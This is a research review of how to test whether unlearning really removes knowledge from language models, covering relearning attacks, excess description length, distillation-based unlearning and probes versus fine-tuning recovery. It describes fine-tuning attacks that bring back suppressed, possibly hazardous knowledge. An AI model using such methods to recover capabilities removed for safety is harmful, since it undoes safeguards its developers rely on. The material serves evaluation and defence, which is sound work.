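The only baseline Rupa and Andy give is hard to interpret. They list the unedited model at two steps, although it still knew the secret and should have been above the threshold from the start. Taken literally, this means the edited model relearned the secret faster than a model that had never forgotten it. The cause is unclear, but differences of one or two steps are too small to support much of a conclusion.

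They also point out that a probe still distinguished the secret from other text with perfect accuracy. This adds little evidence of retained knowledge, because they found that a probe trained on one memorised string and one control can do this on any model just by recognising the tokens.

In a separate test, they included a control with random weights and fine-tuned the models on background text that never mentioned the secret. The unedited model gave the secret a probability of 0.99998 after one step. Over 50 steps, the edited model stayed below 0.0026 and the control below 0.016. So the edited model showed no sign of retaining the secret when the training text didn't supply it. However, the edit may have hidden the secret too well for background text to bring it back.

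For another experiment, Rupa and Andy had already trained a network close to the comparison they needed. It had the same design, but the completions for its training prompts changed on every pass, so it learned to handle such prompts without storing a fixed answer. They compared its activations with those of other models but don't report how many steps it needed to learn a secret. With that number, they could have calculated savings. Their claim about the one-step secret could be right, but the speed alone doesn't establish it.

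### Learned and never-learned facts in the same model

In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) examines whether a language model relearns a fact faster because it once learned that particular fact, or only because the words and the type of question are familiar. Zhou takes the baseline from other facts rather than from another model.

Zhou fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open-weight model with about 1.5 billion parameters, on invented facts such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium". Each fact had one of three histories:

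| History | What the model read about Myrorak and zoridium |
|---|---|
| Learned | Myrorak's element is zoridium. |
| Control | Myrorak has a certain registry code, and the element of something else, Dalooq, is zoridium. |
| Wrong answer | Myrorak's element is queltrium. |

In the control history, the model saw both names equally often but never learned the link between them, which Zhou calls the *binding*. The wrong-answer history tests another explanation, that the model just gets better at answering questions about Myrorak's element, whatever the answer.

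Some facts are easier to learn than others, so Zhou trained several copies of the model and rotated the facts' histories across them. A fact that one copy learned served as a control in another, and every copy contained facts with each history. The main results come from 192 facts that Zhou had set aside while choosing the settings.

Zhou then trained every copy on a stream of about 3,000 new facts, which made it partly forget the old ones. After 100 steps, Zhou retrained the model on each fact separately, using two sentences that stated the right answer, and tested it with differently worded prompts. The two sentences were the same for all three training histories.

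The main measure is not savings in Ebbinghaus's sense. It is the gain in the *log-odds* of the right answer,

log(p ÷ (1 − p)),

where p is the answer's probability among eight possible answers. Zhou averaged the gain after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 training steps and subtracted the control's gain from that of the learned fact. The first experiment used only these two histories, and Zhou then rebuilt it with all three. Both used three random seeds.

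| Comparison | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Mean | 95% intervals entirely above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned − control, first experiment | 0.160 | 0.209 | 0.162 | 0.177 | 3 of 3 |
| Learned − control, rebuild | 0.239 | 0.189 | 0.081 | 0.170 | 2 of 3 |
| Wrong answer − control, rebuild | 0.022 | 0.009 | −0.036 | −0.002 | 0 of 3 |
| Learned − wrong answer, rebuild | 0.217 | 0.180 | 0.117 | 0.171 | 3 of 3 |

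An advantage of 0.177 means that early relearning multiplied the odds of the right answer by a factor about 19% larger for learned facts than for controls. The rebuild gave almost the same average, but the advantage was much smaller in its third seed, where the interval included zero. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain with so few seeds.

Wrong answers gave no advantage on average, so practice with the question doesn't seem to explain the result. However, a wrong answer could interfere with the right one and slow relearning, which might cancel out a small benefit from practice. The gap between learned facts and wrong answers is therefore best read as an upper limit on what the binding contributes.

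Zhou also converted the result into steps. Facts that the model had never seen in any form took a median of 3.7 to 4.0 steps to reach a probability of 0.9. Learned facts got there about 0.69 steps sooner than controls, which is about 18% of the time a new fact took. This estimate is rougher than the log-odds result because the new facts were a separate group and Zhou measured progress after two and four steps, then interpolated the times in between. For one of the three seeds, the interval included zero.

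### Facts that the model had only partly forgotten

After 100 steps of new training, the model's log-odds of the right answer were still about 0.4 higher for learned facts than for controls. Subtracting each fact's starting level doesn't fully remove its influence, because the starting level can also affect how fast a fact improves. Zhou adjusted for it in two ways, and the advantage for learned facts remained positive in every seed. One adjustment estimates the advantage if starting levels were equal, which may require extrapolating beyond the data.

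Zhou tried to make the model forget more by overwriting facts with wrong answers at a higher learning rate. The gap fell to about 0.09, but only because the model had stopped working properly, and Zhou excluded those results.

The measure can also mislead when a model still remembers the learned facts very well. Before the stream of new facts began, the learned facts had an "advantage" of −4.89 because the model was already nearly certain of them. They had little room to improve, while the controls could improve a lot. Someone who looked only at the gains would have wrongly concluded that the model remembered the learned facts poorly.

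### What controls inside one model can settle

Two models may relearn at different speeds because one remembers more, but also because one is a better learner, unlearning damaged the other, or the learning rate suits one of them better. Facts in the same model share all of these conditions, so a difference in relearning speed between learned and control facts must come from something about the facts. Zhou rotated the histories among the facts, which also rules out the possibility that some facts were simply easier.

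Zhou's controls also distinguish memory of specific material from general familiarity with the subject, which a comparison with a retrained model usually can't do. Suppose an unlearned model has lost the steps of a laboratory procedure but still knows the names of the organisms and equipment. It might relearn the procedure faster than a model that never saw any of this material. If it learned a new procedure with equally familiar organisms and equipment just as fast, the advantage would come from background knowledge, not memory of the original procedure.

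That background knowledge also matters for misuse, though, because it makes the attacker's job easier. A comparison within one model subtracts its effect, so an evaluator still needs a never-trained model to measure how much easier the job is overall.

Good controls are also harder to find for facts from pretraining. Zhou could decide which invented facts the model would learn, but an evaluator can't randomly assign real facts after pretraining. The evaluator would have to write false facts that resemble the real ones, and the model might learn them more slowly because they conflict with other things it knows. The real facts would then seem to show savings even if the model had lost them. The evaluator could check for this by teaching both sets to a never-trained model, if one is available. If that model also learns the real facts faster, at least part of the difference is not due to memory.

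Zhou studied forgetting caused by ordinary training on new facts. Unlearning instead targets particular facts and might make them harder to relearn without affecting the controls. The result shows that a partly forgotten fact can leave a small trace of its own, but not how large that trace would be after unlearning.

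## Measuring how much information fine-tuning supplied

Relearning speed measures how long an attack takes, but not how much the model learned from the attacker's text. A training step can supply a new fact or just repeat something the model already predicts well. Feng and colleagues want evaluators to inject as little information as possible, and to do that, evaluators need a way to measure it.

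In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose a measure called *excess description length* (EDL), the number of bits of useful information that a model gains from its fine-tuning data. They expect EDL to be small when fine-tuning elicits an ability the model already has and large when it teaches a new one. EDL also works for skills such as arithmetic, which Deeb and Roger's test on held-out facts does not cover.

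### Prequential coding

EDL relies on *prequential coding*, short for "predictive sequential" coding, which Dawid developed in 1984. It scores each answer before the model trains on it:

1. Give the model the next question and record the probability p that it assigns to the right answer.
2. Count −log₂ p bits as the cost of that answer.
3. Train the model on the question and its answer.
4. Repeat with the next question and the updated model.

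An answer takes 1 bit to encode if the model gives it a probability of 1/2, and 2 bits if the probability is 1/4. A right answer with a probability of 99% takes only about 0.01 bits.

To see why these bit counts measure information, imagine that Alice has fine-tuned a model and wants to send it to Bob. He has the original model and the training questions, but not the answers. Alice could send him billions of weights, or she could send only the answers and let him repeat the training. They use the current model to compress each answer, so an answer to which the model assigns high probability takes few bits to send. Then they both train on that answer, which keeps their models identical. The total is the number of bits Bob needs to reproduce Alice's model this way. Further passes over the same data add no bits, because he already has the answers.

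### From total cost to EDL

Some of that total may be noise that no amount of training would help the model predict. Donoway and colleagues therefore subtract what the trained model would still pay for the same number of new answers:

EDL = sum of the losses at first exposure − n · final test loss,

where n is the number of training examples and the final test loss is the average cost of a new answer after all training. EDL per example is therefore the average loss at first exposure minus the final test loss.

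Suppose two models answer four-choice questions that all follow one rule. One model already has the rule but doesn't apply it, and the other has to learn it. Both start by guessing, which costs 2 bits per answer. An evaluator trains them on the same eight examples, for as many passes as they need, until each has a test loss of 0.1 bits. The costs during the first pass might look like this:

| Example | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
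|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already has the rule | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| Must learn the rule | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 12.3 |

Each trained model would need 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 bits to encode eight new answers. EDL is therefore 3.3 − 0.8 = 2.5 bits for the model that already had the rule and 12.3 − 0.8 = 11.5 bits for the one that learned it. The two models have the same score as each other before training and also after it.

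Donoway and colleagues also look at how EDL per example changes as the training set grows. It should fall from the start in elicitation, because the first few examples produce most of the improvement. In teaching, it should rise at first, because the model can't generalise from only a handful of examples. They use several toy models to explain both patterns.

### One rule or many facts

In the simplest toy model, the labels are random, so memorising the training labels doesn't help a model predict new ones. If there are four possible labels, each takes 2 bits to encode when the model first sees it, and new labels still take 2 bits after training, so EDL is zero. EDL therefore doesn't count effort or memorisation unless they improve predictions on new examples.

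In another toy model, a single example can greatly improve performance. Suppose a language model assigns equal probability to eight possible rules, each of which gives a different answer to the first question. The right answer has a probability of 1/8, so encoding it takes 3 bits. After training on that answer, the model assigns all its probability to the correct rule, and encoding the later answers takes no more bits. EDL is therefore only 3 bits, however many questions the rule covers.

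This can happen even with a yes-or-no question. If one rule predicts "yes" and seven predict "no", a "yes" supplies 3 bits and leaves one rule. A "no" supplies only 0.19 bits and rules out one of the eight. The average is about 0.54 bits. A yes-or-no answer can sometimes supply more than 1 bit, but never on average.

Donoway and colleagues use this model to explain elicitation. A pretrained model may already have several ways to respond to a task, and one example shows it which to use. But a low EDL doesn't prove that the model already had the ability, because a simple rule also takes little information to learn. For instance, a model could learn from a few examples to choose the longest option.

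Teaching looks different when the task consists of many separate facts. Suppose there are K facts, each training example states one at random, and knowing a fact saves Δ bits whenever it comes up. The test draws on the same K facts. Donoway and colleagues derive

EDL ≈ K · Δ · [1 − (1 + n/K) · e^(−n/K)].

With 100 facts worth 2 bits each, this gives:

| Training examples | Different facts seen | EDL in bits | EDL per example |
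|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 63 | 53 | 0.53 |
| 179 | 83 | 107 | 0.60 |
| 500 | 99 | 192 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 0.20 |

After ten examples, the model knows only a tenth of the facts, so its test loss has barely fallen. Each further example is more useful for a while, until most examples repeat facts the model already knows. The paper's main text places this turning point near full coverage, at about K · ln K examples, or 460 here. But by the paper's formula, EDL per example peaks much earlier, at about 1.79 · K, or 179 examples.

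The measurement also depends on the mix of test questions. If a model learns a rule that saves 1 bit on 5% of the questions, its average loss falls by only 0.05 bits. Learning a narrow but hazardous ability could therefore barely change the average loss on a broad test.

### Learning the answer format

Fine-tuning data often teaches a format along with a subject. If every training answer begins with "The answer is", a model quickly learns to expect those words. This lowers its loss on new examples, which raises EDL even if the model has learned nothing about the subject.

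Donoway and colleagues analyse this by assuming that the loss on each component falls in a straight line. Suppose the format costs 4 bits per example at first and takes 10 examples to learn, while the subject costs 2 bits and takes 1,000. Under that assumption, EDL per example is:

| Training examples | All tokens | Answer tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
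| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

When only the answer tokens are scored, EDL per example rises until the model has learned the subject, as expected when fine-tuning teaches new knowledge. An evaluator who scored all tokens and stopped at 100 examples would instead see EDL per example fall, entirely because of the format, and might wrongly conclude that the model already knew the subject.

This is why Donoway and colleagues advise scoring only the answer tokens, or first putting all answers into a standard form. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), which also uses prequential coding, likewise counts only the label tokens when it measures what a model learns about labels from inputs. But scoring only the answer tokens doesn't remove every superficial gain, because a model can still learn to prefer long options.

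Another suggestion is to teach the format before measuring EDL, for example with a few sample questions in the prompt. But even a short round of format training might bring back an unlearned model's hidden knowledge before the measurement begins, as the five-sample attack by Łucki and colleagues suggests.

### EDL on independent facts

Deeb and Roger's split into supplied facts (T) and held-out facts (V) changes what EDL means. Suppose an evaluator trains models on 628 four-choice questions in T and uses V, whose facts are independent of those in T, as the test set. With invented but plausible losses, three models might give these results:

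| Model | Average loss on T at first exposure | Final loss on V | EDL in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned the facts | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Has the facts but hides them | 0.4 | 0.3 | 63 |
| Has the facts and uses them | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The model that never learned the facts can memorise all of T during the attack, which is 628 × 2 = 1,256 bits of fresh learning. Its EDL is still zero because the answers are effectively random labels to that model, so memorising those in T doesn't help with V.

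On independent facts, teaching contributes nothing to EDL, so a positive EDL suggests latent knowledge. This differs from tasks with a general rule, where a high EDL suggests teaching. An EDL of zero could mean that the model has no knowledge of V, that it used its knowledge from the start, or that the attack failed to bring the knowledge out. The final loss on V separates the second case from the other two, but it can't distinguish a failed attack from missing knowledge.

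If the evaluator instead tested the models on reworded questions from T, the never-trained model's final loss could fall to almost zero. EDL would then be about 1,256 bits and would measure how much the attacker had taught it.

In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured memorisation directly by training LoRA adapters on random sequences. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights trained while the original model stays fixed. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained exactly 704 bits. The adapters stored up to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter but gained practically nothing on sequences they hadn't seen. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, an adapter with 550,000 parameters stored about 1.2 million bits, almost a thousand times what T contains. A model can therefore learn a great deal from an attack that leaves EDL near zero.

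Prequential coding also lets every fact in T serve as a held-out fact, because the model answers each question before training on it. A model that doesn't know the facts should average at least 2 bits per answer, provided the questions contain no clues and the right option is equally likely to be in any position. In the example above, encoding the answers in T took 1,256 bits for the model that never learned them but only 251 bits for the one that hid them. This 80% reduction is similar to savings, but it is measured in bits instead of steps, and its baseline comes from the design of the questions.

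### Errors from overconfidence and small samples

EDL is zero on random labels only if the model starts with sensible probabilities. Before training, Qwen2.5-0.5B needed an average of 1,068 bits to encode each of Tan and colleagues' random sequences, because it assigned high probability to other tokens. If it learned only that all 2,048 tokens were equally likely, it would need an average of 364 fewer bits for each new sequence. EDL would then be positive even though the model had learned nothing about any particular sequence.

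An unlearned model could produce the same error on V. Suppose it starts out confident in arbitrary wrong answers, with a loss of 5 bits each, and training on T teaches it to guess evenly, which lowers the loss to 2 bits. Its EDL would be positive even though it showed no knowledge of V. Evaluators should also check that the final loss on V is below 2 bits, or below the loss of a never-trained model if the questions contain clues.

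Too much training can cause the opposite error. A model that has memorised T may become overconfident about V, which raises the test loss and can make EDL negative. Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is at least zero on average only when no training step is expected to raise the loss on new data. In practice, meeting this condition means stopping training before the model overfits.

Sampling error in EDL can also be large because the formula multiplies the test loss by n. With 628 questions in T, an error of 0.05 bits in the measured loss on V would change EDL by about 31 bits, half of the 63 bits in the example. Donoway and colleagues recommend reporting confidence intervals, and their variance analysis suggests a test set at least about as large as the training set.

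### What the experiments found

Donoway and colleagues summarise results from a companion paper, which appears to be *Bits That Count*. The experiments used Llama, Qwen and TinyStories models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. As the training set grew, EDL per token fell steadily in elicitation but rose at first in teaching, which matches the toy models' predictions. Shuffling the labels reduced EDL to near zero.

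The best evidence comes from an experiment that changed what a model knew beforehand. The researchers first taught the model a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with operator symbols, and then measured EDL on the target task. The pattern changed from teaching to elicitation, and the amount of information needed fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. This is more convincing than comparing different tasks, because tasks also differ in difficulty.

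*Bits That Count* reports that when a model already had an ability, a few bits from a single example were often enough to unlock much of its best performance. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. The models either had or lacked these abilities, and no unlearning method had suppressed them, so the results don't establish that EDL would behave the same way on suppressed knowledge.

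Donoway and colleagues also compared adapters with full fine-tuning. In elicitation, adapters began to fall behind when EDL exceeded roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter, whereas in teaching the threshold was above 1 bit. The teaching threshold is fairly close to the 2 to 3.4 bits per parameter that Tan and colleagues found an adapter can store, so those adapters may have been reaching their capacity. Capacity probably doesn't explain the elicitation threshold, which is at most a twentieth of what an adapter can store. Donoway and colleagues don't settle what causes either threshold.

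### Limiting how much an attack can teach

An evaluator can also limit the information in an attack by training very few parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters.

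A change to 100 parameters can't supply many independent facts. If each parameter is a 32-bit number, they can hold at most 3,200 bits, enough for the answers to 1,600 four-choice questions. In practice the limit is probably much lower. Tan and colleagues found that full fine-tuning of a small model stored about 4 bits per parameter, and at that rate 100 parameters could hold about 200 answers. If an attack that changed only 100 parameters brought back thousands of independent answers, most of them must already have been in the weights.

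This argument works without a never-trained model, provided the evaluator chooses the parameters without looking at the answers, since the choice could itself carry information. The argument is much weaker for skills, because a simple rule or an answer format might take only a few hundred bits, few enough for a model to learn it from scratch within the limit.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) adds controls for this problem. The evaluator trains different fractions of a model's parameters, usually for 100 steps, and divides each result by the result of training all of them. The evaluator then repeats the procedure on similar models that probably lack the behaviour, and on other behaviours that the model probably isn't hiding. The hypothesis is that training fewer parameters will weaken the result less for a hidden behaviour than for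 the controls.

### Dependence on the training method

EDL depends on the training procedure as well as on the model and dataset. With a lower learning rate, the model that already had the rule in the eight-example comparison might have losses of 2.0, 1.9, 1.7, 1.5, 1.2, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 bits, for a total of 10.2. If it eventually reached the same test loss, its EDL would be 9.4 bits instead of 2.5, close to the 11.5 bits of the model that had to learn the rule. Donoway and colleagues therefore advise keeping the training procedure fixed when comparing models, though one learning rate may still suit some models better than others.

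They also limit their analysis to supervised fine-tuning, in which the training data contains the answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and learns from rewards, so the attacker supplies information differently. Tan and colleagues compared the two methods by planting secret numbers in the training records for a task. With supervised fine-tuning, the model stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets and 60% in eight-digit ones. With GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, it stored none, because it rarely or never guessed the secrets and so was almost never rewarded for them.

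If reinforcement learning led a model to produce a long, specific secret, the model would be more likely to have had the secret already. This reasoning would not work for four-choice questions, because random guesses are right a quarter of the time and the model can learn the answers from the resulting rewards.

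## Models with the same answers and different relearning

A system can still contain knowledge it was meant to forget even if it answers every question exactly as a model never trained on it would, so unlearning can appear to have succeeded when it hasn't. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) built such a system out of two language models. Inputs that mention a forgotten subject go to a model that never learned about it, and all other inputs go to a model that did. The answers about forgotten subjects all come from the first model, but the second still has the facts.

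Such a system would have to be built deliberately. To test whether ordinary training can have the same effect, Lee and colleagues took a model that had the unwanted knowledge and trained it to copy one that had never had it.

### Copying a never-trained model

They ran the experiment once with languages and once with arithmetic. Each time, they first trained two models of the same design. The *original model* learned from all the data. (The paper calls it the reference model, but unlike a retrained reference, it learned from the forget data.) The *oracle* is a never-trained model, meaning it learned without the forget data.

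| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | About 100 million weights | About 300 million weights |
| Ability to keep | English | Addition and subtraction |
| Ability to remove | Korean | Multiplication and division |
| Original model's training | 1 billion tokens of English and 1 billion of Korean | About 100 million tokens of English and all four kinds of arithmetic |
| Oracle's training | 1 billion tokens of English | About 100 million tokens of English, addition and subtraction |
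| Relearning attack | 500 steps, about 8 million tokens | 500 steps, about 2 million tokens |
| Measure of relearning | Loss on new Korean text | Accuracy on new problems |

Next they trained two students to copy the oracle. One started from the original model's weights and the other from random weights. Both students read text of every kind, including the Korean or the multiplication. But instead of learning to predict the next token in the text, they learned to give each possible token the same probability as the oracle did. The loss was the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

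KL = Σ p(x) · log(p(x) ÷ q(x)),

where p(x) is the oracle's probability for token x, q(x) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. It is zero only if the two agree completely. If the oracle gave two tokens 50% each and the student gave them 90% and 10%, the divergence would be about 0.74 bits. For both students it fell close to zero, a much closer match than a comparison of right and wrong answers would require.

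Finally, they fine-tuned the oracle and both students on the forget data. They tried ten learning rates and tested the models every five steps to compare the best result an attacker could get at each point.

In both experiments, the student that began as the original model relearned much faster than the oracle at every learning rate. The student that began with random weights relearned at about the oracle's speed. Lee and colleagues later added that the oracle reached about 50% accuracy in the arithmetic attack. Much of what that attack achieved was therefore fresh learning.

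### How equal outputs can hide different weights

All three models had the same design, gave nearly the same outputs before the attack, and went through the same attack. Both students also copied the oracle on the same text, so the difference between them comes from their starting weights. One student's starting weights came from training on a billion tokens of Korean, over a hundred times as much as the attack supplied, and copying the oracle had not erased the effects of that training.

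Yong and colleagues proved that identical answers can come from different activations. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, show why this matters once training resumes. Suppose a model's output on input x is w · φ(x), where φ(x) is the activations just before the last layer and w is that layer's weights. A training step on example a that updates only w changes the output on another example b by

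−η · g · (φ(a) · φ(b)),

where η is the learning rate and g is the slope of the loss at the model's current output on a. Two models with the same outputs have the same g, but φ(a) · φ(b) can differ.

For example, suppose two models have last-layer weights of zero, so both output 0 for a and b, and no test of their answers can distinguish them. Suppose also that −η · g is 1. The first model's activations are (1, 0) for a and (0, 1) for b, and the second's are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). After one step on a, both models output 1 for a, but the first still outputs 0 for b, while the second outputs 0.8.

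Dolgova and colleagues also compared eight unlearning methods on image classifiers. The more a model's features differed from those of retrained models, the more its behaviour differed from theirs after partial relearning. Correcting the features generally reduced this difference in behaviour. However, different features don't always mean retained memory. The unlearned models whose features differed most had worse features for learning something new. When the researchers trained a new last layer to classify flowers, these models reached only 75.5% accuracy, compared with 90.3% for the retrained models.

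In the language experiment, the student built on the original model had trained on more text than the oracle, and on two languages instead of one, so it may have become better at learning languages in general. Fine-tuning the models on a third language, new to all of them, would show how much of the advantage was specific to Korean. The experiment also used small models and tested very broad abilities, and Korean made up half of the original model's training data. Hazardous biology would be a tiny fraction of a real model's data and might leave a weaker trace.

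### Damaging the starting weights

If the starting weights are responsible, damaging them before the copying begins should slow relearning, and more damage should slow it further. Lee and colleagues tested this with a method they call UNDO. They first unlearn the original model in an ordinary way, then mix its weights with random noise:

damaged weights = (1 − α) · unlearned weights + α · β · noise.

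The damaged model (the student) then learns to copy the undamaged one (the teacher) until it has recovered most of its permitted abilities. The student is undamaged at α = 0 and starts from scratch when α and β are both 1. In both the language and arithmetic experiments, relearning became slower as α increased. This is good evidence for the explanation, because all the students were copying the same teacher.

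Repairing the damage takes a lot of compute. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as the oracle but used 60–80% of the compute needed to train the oracle. Closing half the gap between ordinary unlearning and the oracle took around 30%. In an online discussion of the paper, Fabien Roger, who helped develop the test on held-out facts, called the UNDO results underwhelming. On WMDP, the method slowed relearning in a model with 2 billion weights but lowered its MMLU score by 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off.

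Copying into fresh weights can also pass on knowledge if the teacher still has it, as an unlearned teacher might and the oracle did not. In the same discussion, Lee and colleagues gave the example of a teacher that has knowledge of a company's data centres in two cities, one of them secret. Given a harmless sentence about the public one, the teacher also assigns some probability to the secret city, and the student learns both. They saw something similar in a preliminary experiment with simple stories, where the student did well on the forget data even after that data was removed from the copying text. A match in the most likely answer is therefore much weaker evidence than a match in all the probabilities.

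In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Bruce Lee, the paper's first author, suspects that no low-compute method can robustly remove knowledge from a finished model, because the same weights support many abilities. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that training a model to give the right outputs is not enough. It doesn't rule out methods that deliberately change the weights, some of which resisted relearning in the image classifiers that Siddiqui and colleagues tested.

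### Models with known contents

Researchers often try to detect hidden knowledge without attacking a model, for instance by training a probe on its activations. To test whether such a method works, they need models whose contents they already know. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) built three kinds of such models and called them anchors.

Kaleem invented 156 people and assigned each a birth city from a list of 12, so random guessing is right 8.3% of the time. The models were meant to learn and then forget the birth cities of 48 people, and to learn and keep those of another 60. No model learned the cities of the remaining 48, who served as controls. The experiment used GPT-2 Small, with 124 million weights, and Qwen3-0.6B-Base, with 596 million.

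| Anchor | How Kaleem made it | State of the 48 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Fine-tuned the base model on all 108 people | Stored and used |
| Absent | Fine-tuned the base model without the 48 people | Never learned |
| Suppressed | Unlearned the present anchor with its lower layers frozen | Stored but hidden |

The suppressed anchors resemble Deeb and Roger's model that hid selected birthdays. The suppressed anchors have the same lower layers as the present anchor, so any information about the cities in the present anchor's lower-layer activations is also in theirs. A test that can't distinguish a suppressed anchor from an absent one can't show that an unlearning method removed anything.

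The present anchor can also expose mistakes in the evaluation. In an earlier version of the study, it scored only 38% on facts it had been trained to know, because a software error misnumbered the words of padded prompts in GPT-2. Fixing the error raised the score to 100%.

Kaleem scored every model on each of the 48 people and compared the scores with the absent anchor's using *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen score from one model is higher than one from the other, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the test finds no difference. The compared models had forgotten to a similar degree and, as far as possible, had similar damage to their other abilities.

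Ordinary questions couldn't separate the suppressed anchors from the absent one. AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.55, and rewording the questions hardly helped. Three other tests could separate them:

- A *linear probe* tries to predict the city from the model's activations. Kaleem always tested it on people whose prompts it had not trained on.
- The *logit lens* applies the model's final layer to activations from partway through the network, which gives an early version of its prediction.
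- *Relearning gain* is the improvement on half of the forgotten people after fine-tuning on the other half, compared with fine-tuning on people the model never learned.

Relearning gain is a version of the test on held-out facts, so the gain should not come from fresh learning. Despite its name, it doesn't measure speed.

### Opposite verdicts from probes and relearning

Kaleem then applied the tests to ordinary unlearning methods. These are the AUROC values for Qwen3, where NPO is negative preference optimisation:

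| Test | Suppressed anchors | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last block of layers | 0.83–0.88 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Logit lens, middle layers | 0.88–0.99 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Relearning gain | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |

The range for relearning gain in the suppressed anchors also includes GPT-2.

The probe and relearning results conflict most clearly for RMU. The probe did no better on the RMU model than on one that had never learned the facts, which on its own would suggest that RMU had removed them. But after fine-tuning on half of the people, the RMU model improved on the rest at least as much as the suppressed anchors did, which on its own would suggest that RMU had hidden the facts.

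The way Kaleem applied RMU suggests that the relearning result was correct. The training changed only parts of blocks 18 to 20, out of 28, and pushed the activations at block 21 towards a random direction. The probes read the activations at block 21 and at the last block, both after this disruption. The blocks before 18 were identical to those in the present anchor, and the logit lens still found traces of the answers in the middle layers. The activations that the probes read probably no longer revealed the city, as the probe results indicated, but this is little evidence about the weights in earlier layers.

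For NPO, the conflict is weaker than Kaleem's summary suggests. The probe at the last block and the relearning test both gave AUROCs of about 0.6, while a second probe, at block 21, gave only 0.54. Kaleem interprets the two 0.6 results differently because the suppressed anchors score much higher on the probe than on relearning, which makes 0.6 relatively low for the probe but fairly high for relearning. That reasoning is sensible, but with 48 people the standard error of an AUROC is up to about 0.06, and Kaleem ran the relearning test on only one absent anchor, so that test's normal variation is unknown. On GPT-2, the probes gave 0.52 to 0.61 for the two usable NPO models, and relearning gave 0.69 and 0.61.

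Kaleem also reports that the RMU model gained 3.2 times as much from relearning as the present anchor, once the absent anchor's gain is subtracted from both. This figure means little because the present anchor already gave the right answers and had almost no room to improve. Kaleem acknowledges that the scale is unstable when the present and absent anchors barely differ.

If probes and relearning can disagree, finding no knowledge with one of them is not enough to show that the knowledge is gone. A probe detects information only in the activations it reads and only in a form it can use. Relearning can work from anything in the weights, but it depends on the training text, the learning rate and the model's general ability to learn. A positive result can be convincing by itself if a model never trained on that knowledge doesn't produce it under the same conditions, but a negative result mostly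 rules out the kind of hiding that the test can detect.

The anchors represent only one kind of hiding, in which the lower layers stay intact, and all of these tests might miss facts hidden in another way. The facts were also very simple, with single-token answers, and the models learned them by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger found that such facts can respond to unlearning very differently from facts learned in pretraining, so Kaleem's numbers may not apply to large models or to natural knowledge. The basic lesson that a clean probe doesn't prove removal is safer, because it needs only one counterexample.

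### Answers that are too unlikely

One test flagged every unlearned model from its output probabilities alone. Kaleem compared the log-probability each model gave the correct city with the absent anchor's. A model with no information about a person should not give that person's true birth city a lower probability than other cities, but the unlearned models did. On GPT-2, the correct city averaged −9.0 nats (natural-log units) in the absent anchor and −33 and −36 in the two NPO models. On Qwen3, it was 23 to 46 nats below the absent anchor's level after NPO and about 8 nats below after RMU.

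Some of this was general damage, since NPO also lowered the probability of the right city for people no model had learned about. But under NPO and RMU, the log-probability of the right city fell by a further 7 to 32 nats for the people targeted by unlearning, so the training suppressed those answers in particular. As with the model that always answers 1949 instead of 1948, someone could use this suppression to work out the right answer. The suppression doesn't prove that the original memory survived, because unlearning trains on the correct answers and could have created it.

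Kaleem's models gave the right answers too little probability, whereas Yang and Yeung's gave them too much, although Kaleem describes the two results as the same effect. Yang and Yeung taught invented facts to several small models and examined unlearned versions that closely matched a retrained model on the phrasings used in training. On new phrasings, the unlearned models' loss on the forgotten facts was 2.82 nats lower than that of a model that had never learned them, so they gave the right answers about 17 times the probability. An evaluator should therefore look for a gap in either direction and include questions that the unlearning method did not train on.

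A model can also pass this test and still have the knowledge. Yang and Yeung took models that knew the facts and lowered the scores of the correct answers by a fixed amount before converting them to probabilities. In 12 of 45 combinations of model and random seed, the result happened to be close enough to the retrained model's level to pass every test that didn't involve further training. Lee and colleagues' first student should pass too, because they trained it to match the oracle's probabilities. Relearning exposed the knowledge in that student, and Yang and Yeung expect it to expose the score penalty as well.

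### Using several tests

Kaleem recommends three rules for reporting results. Researchers should report a model's answers only alongside those of a matched never-trained model. They should report the log-probability of the forgotten answers relative to that model. They should include at least one test of the model's activations and one attempt to recover the knowledge, and expect the two to disagree sometimes.

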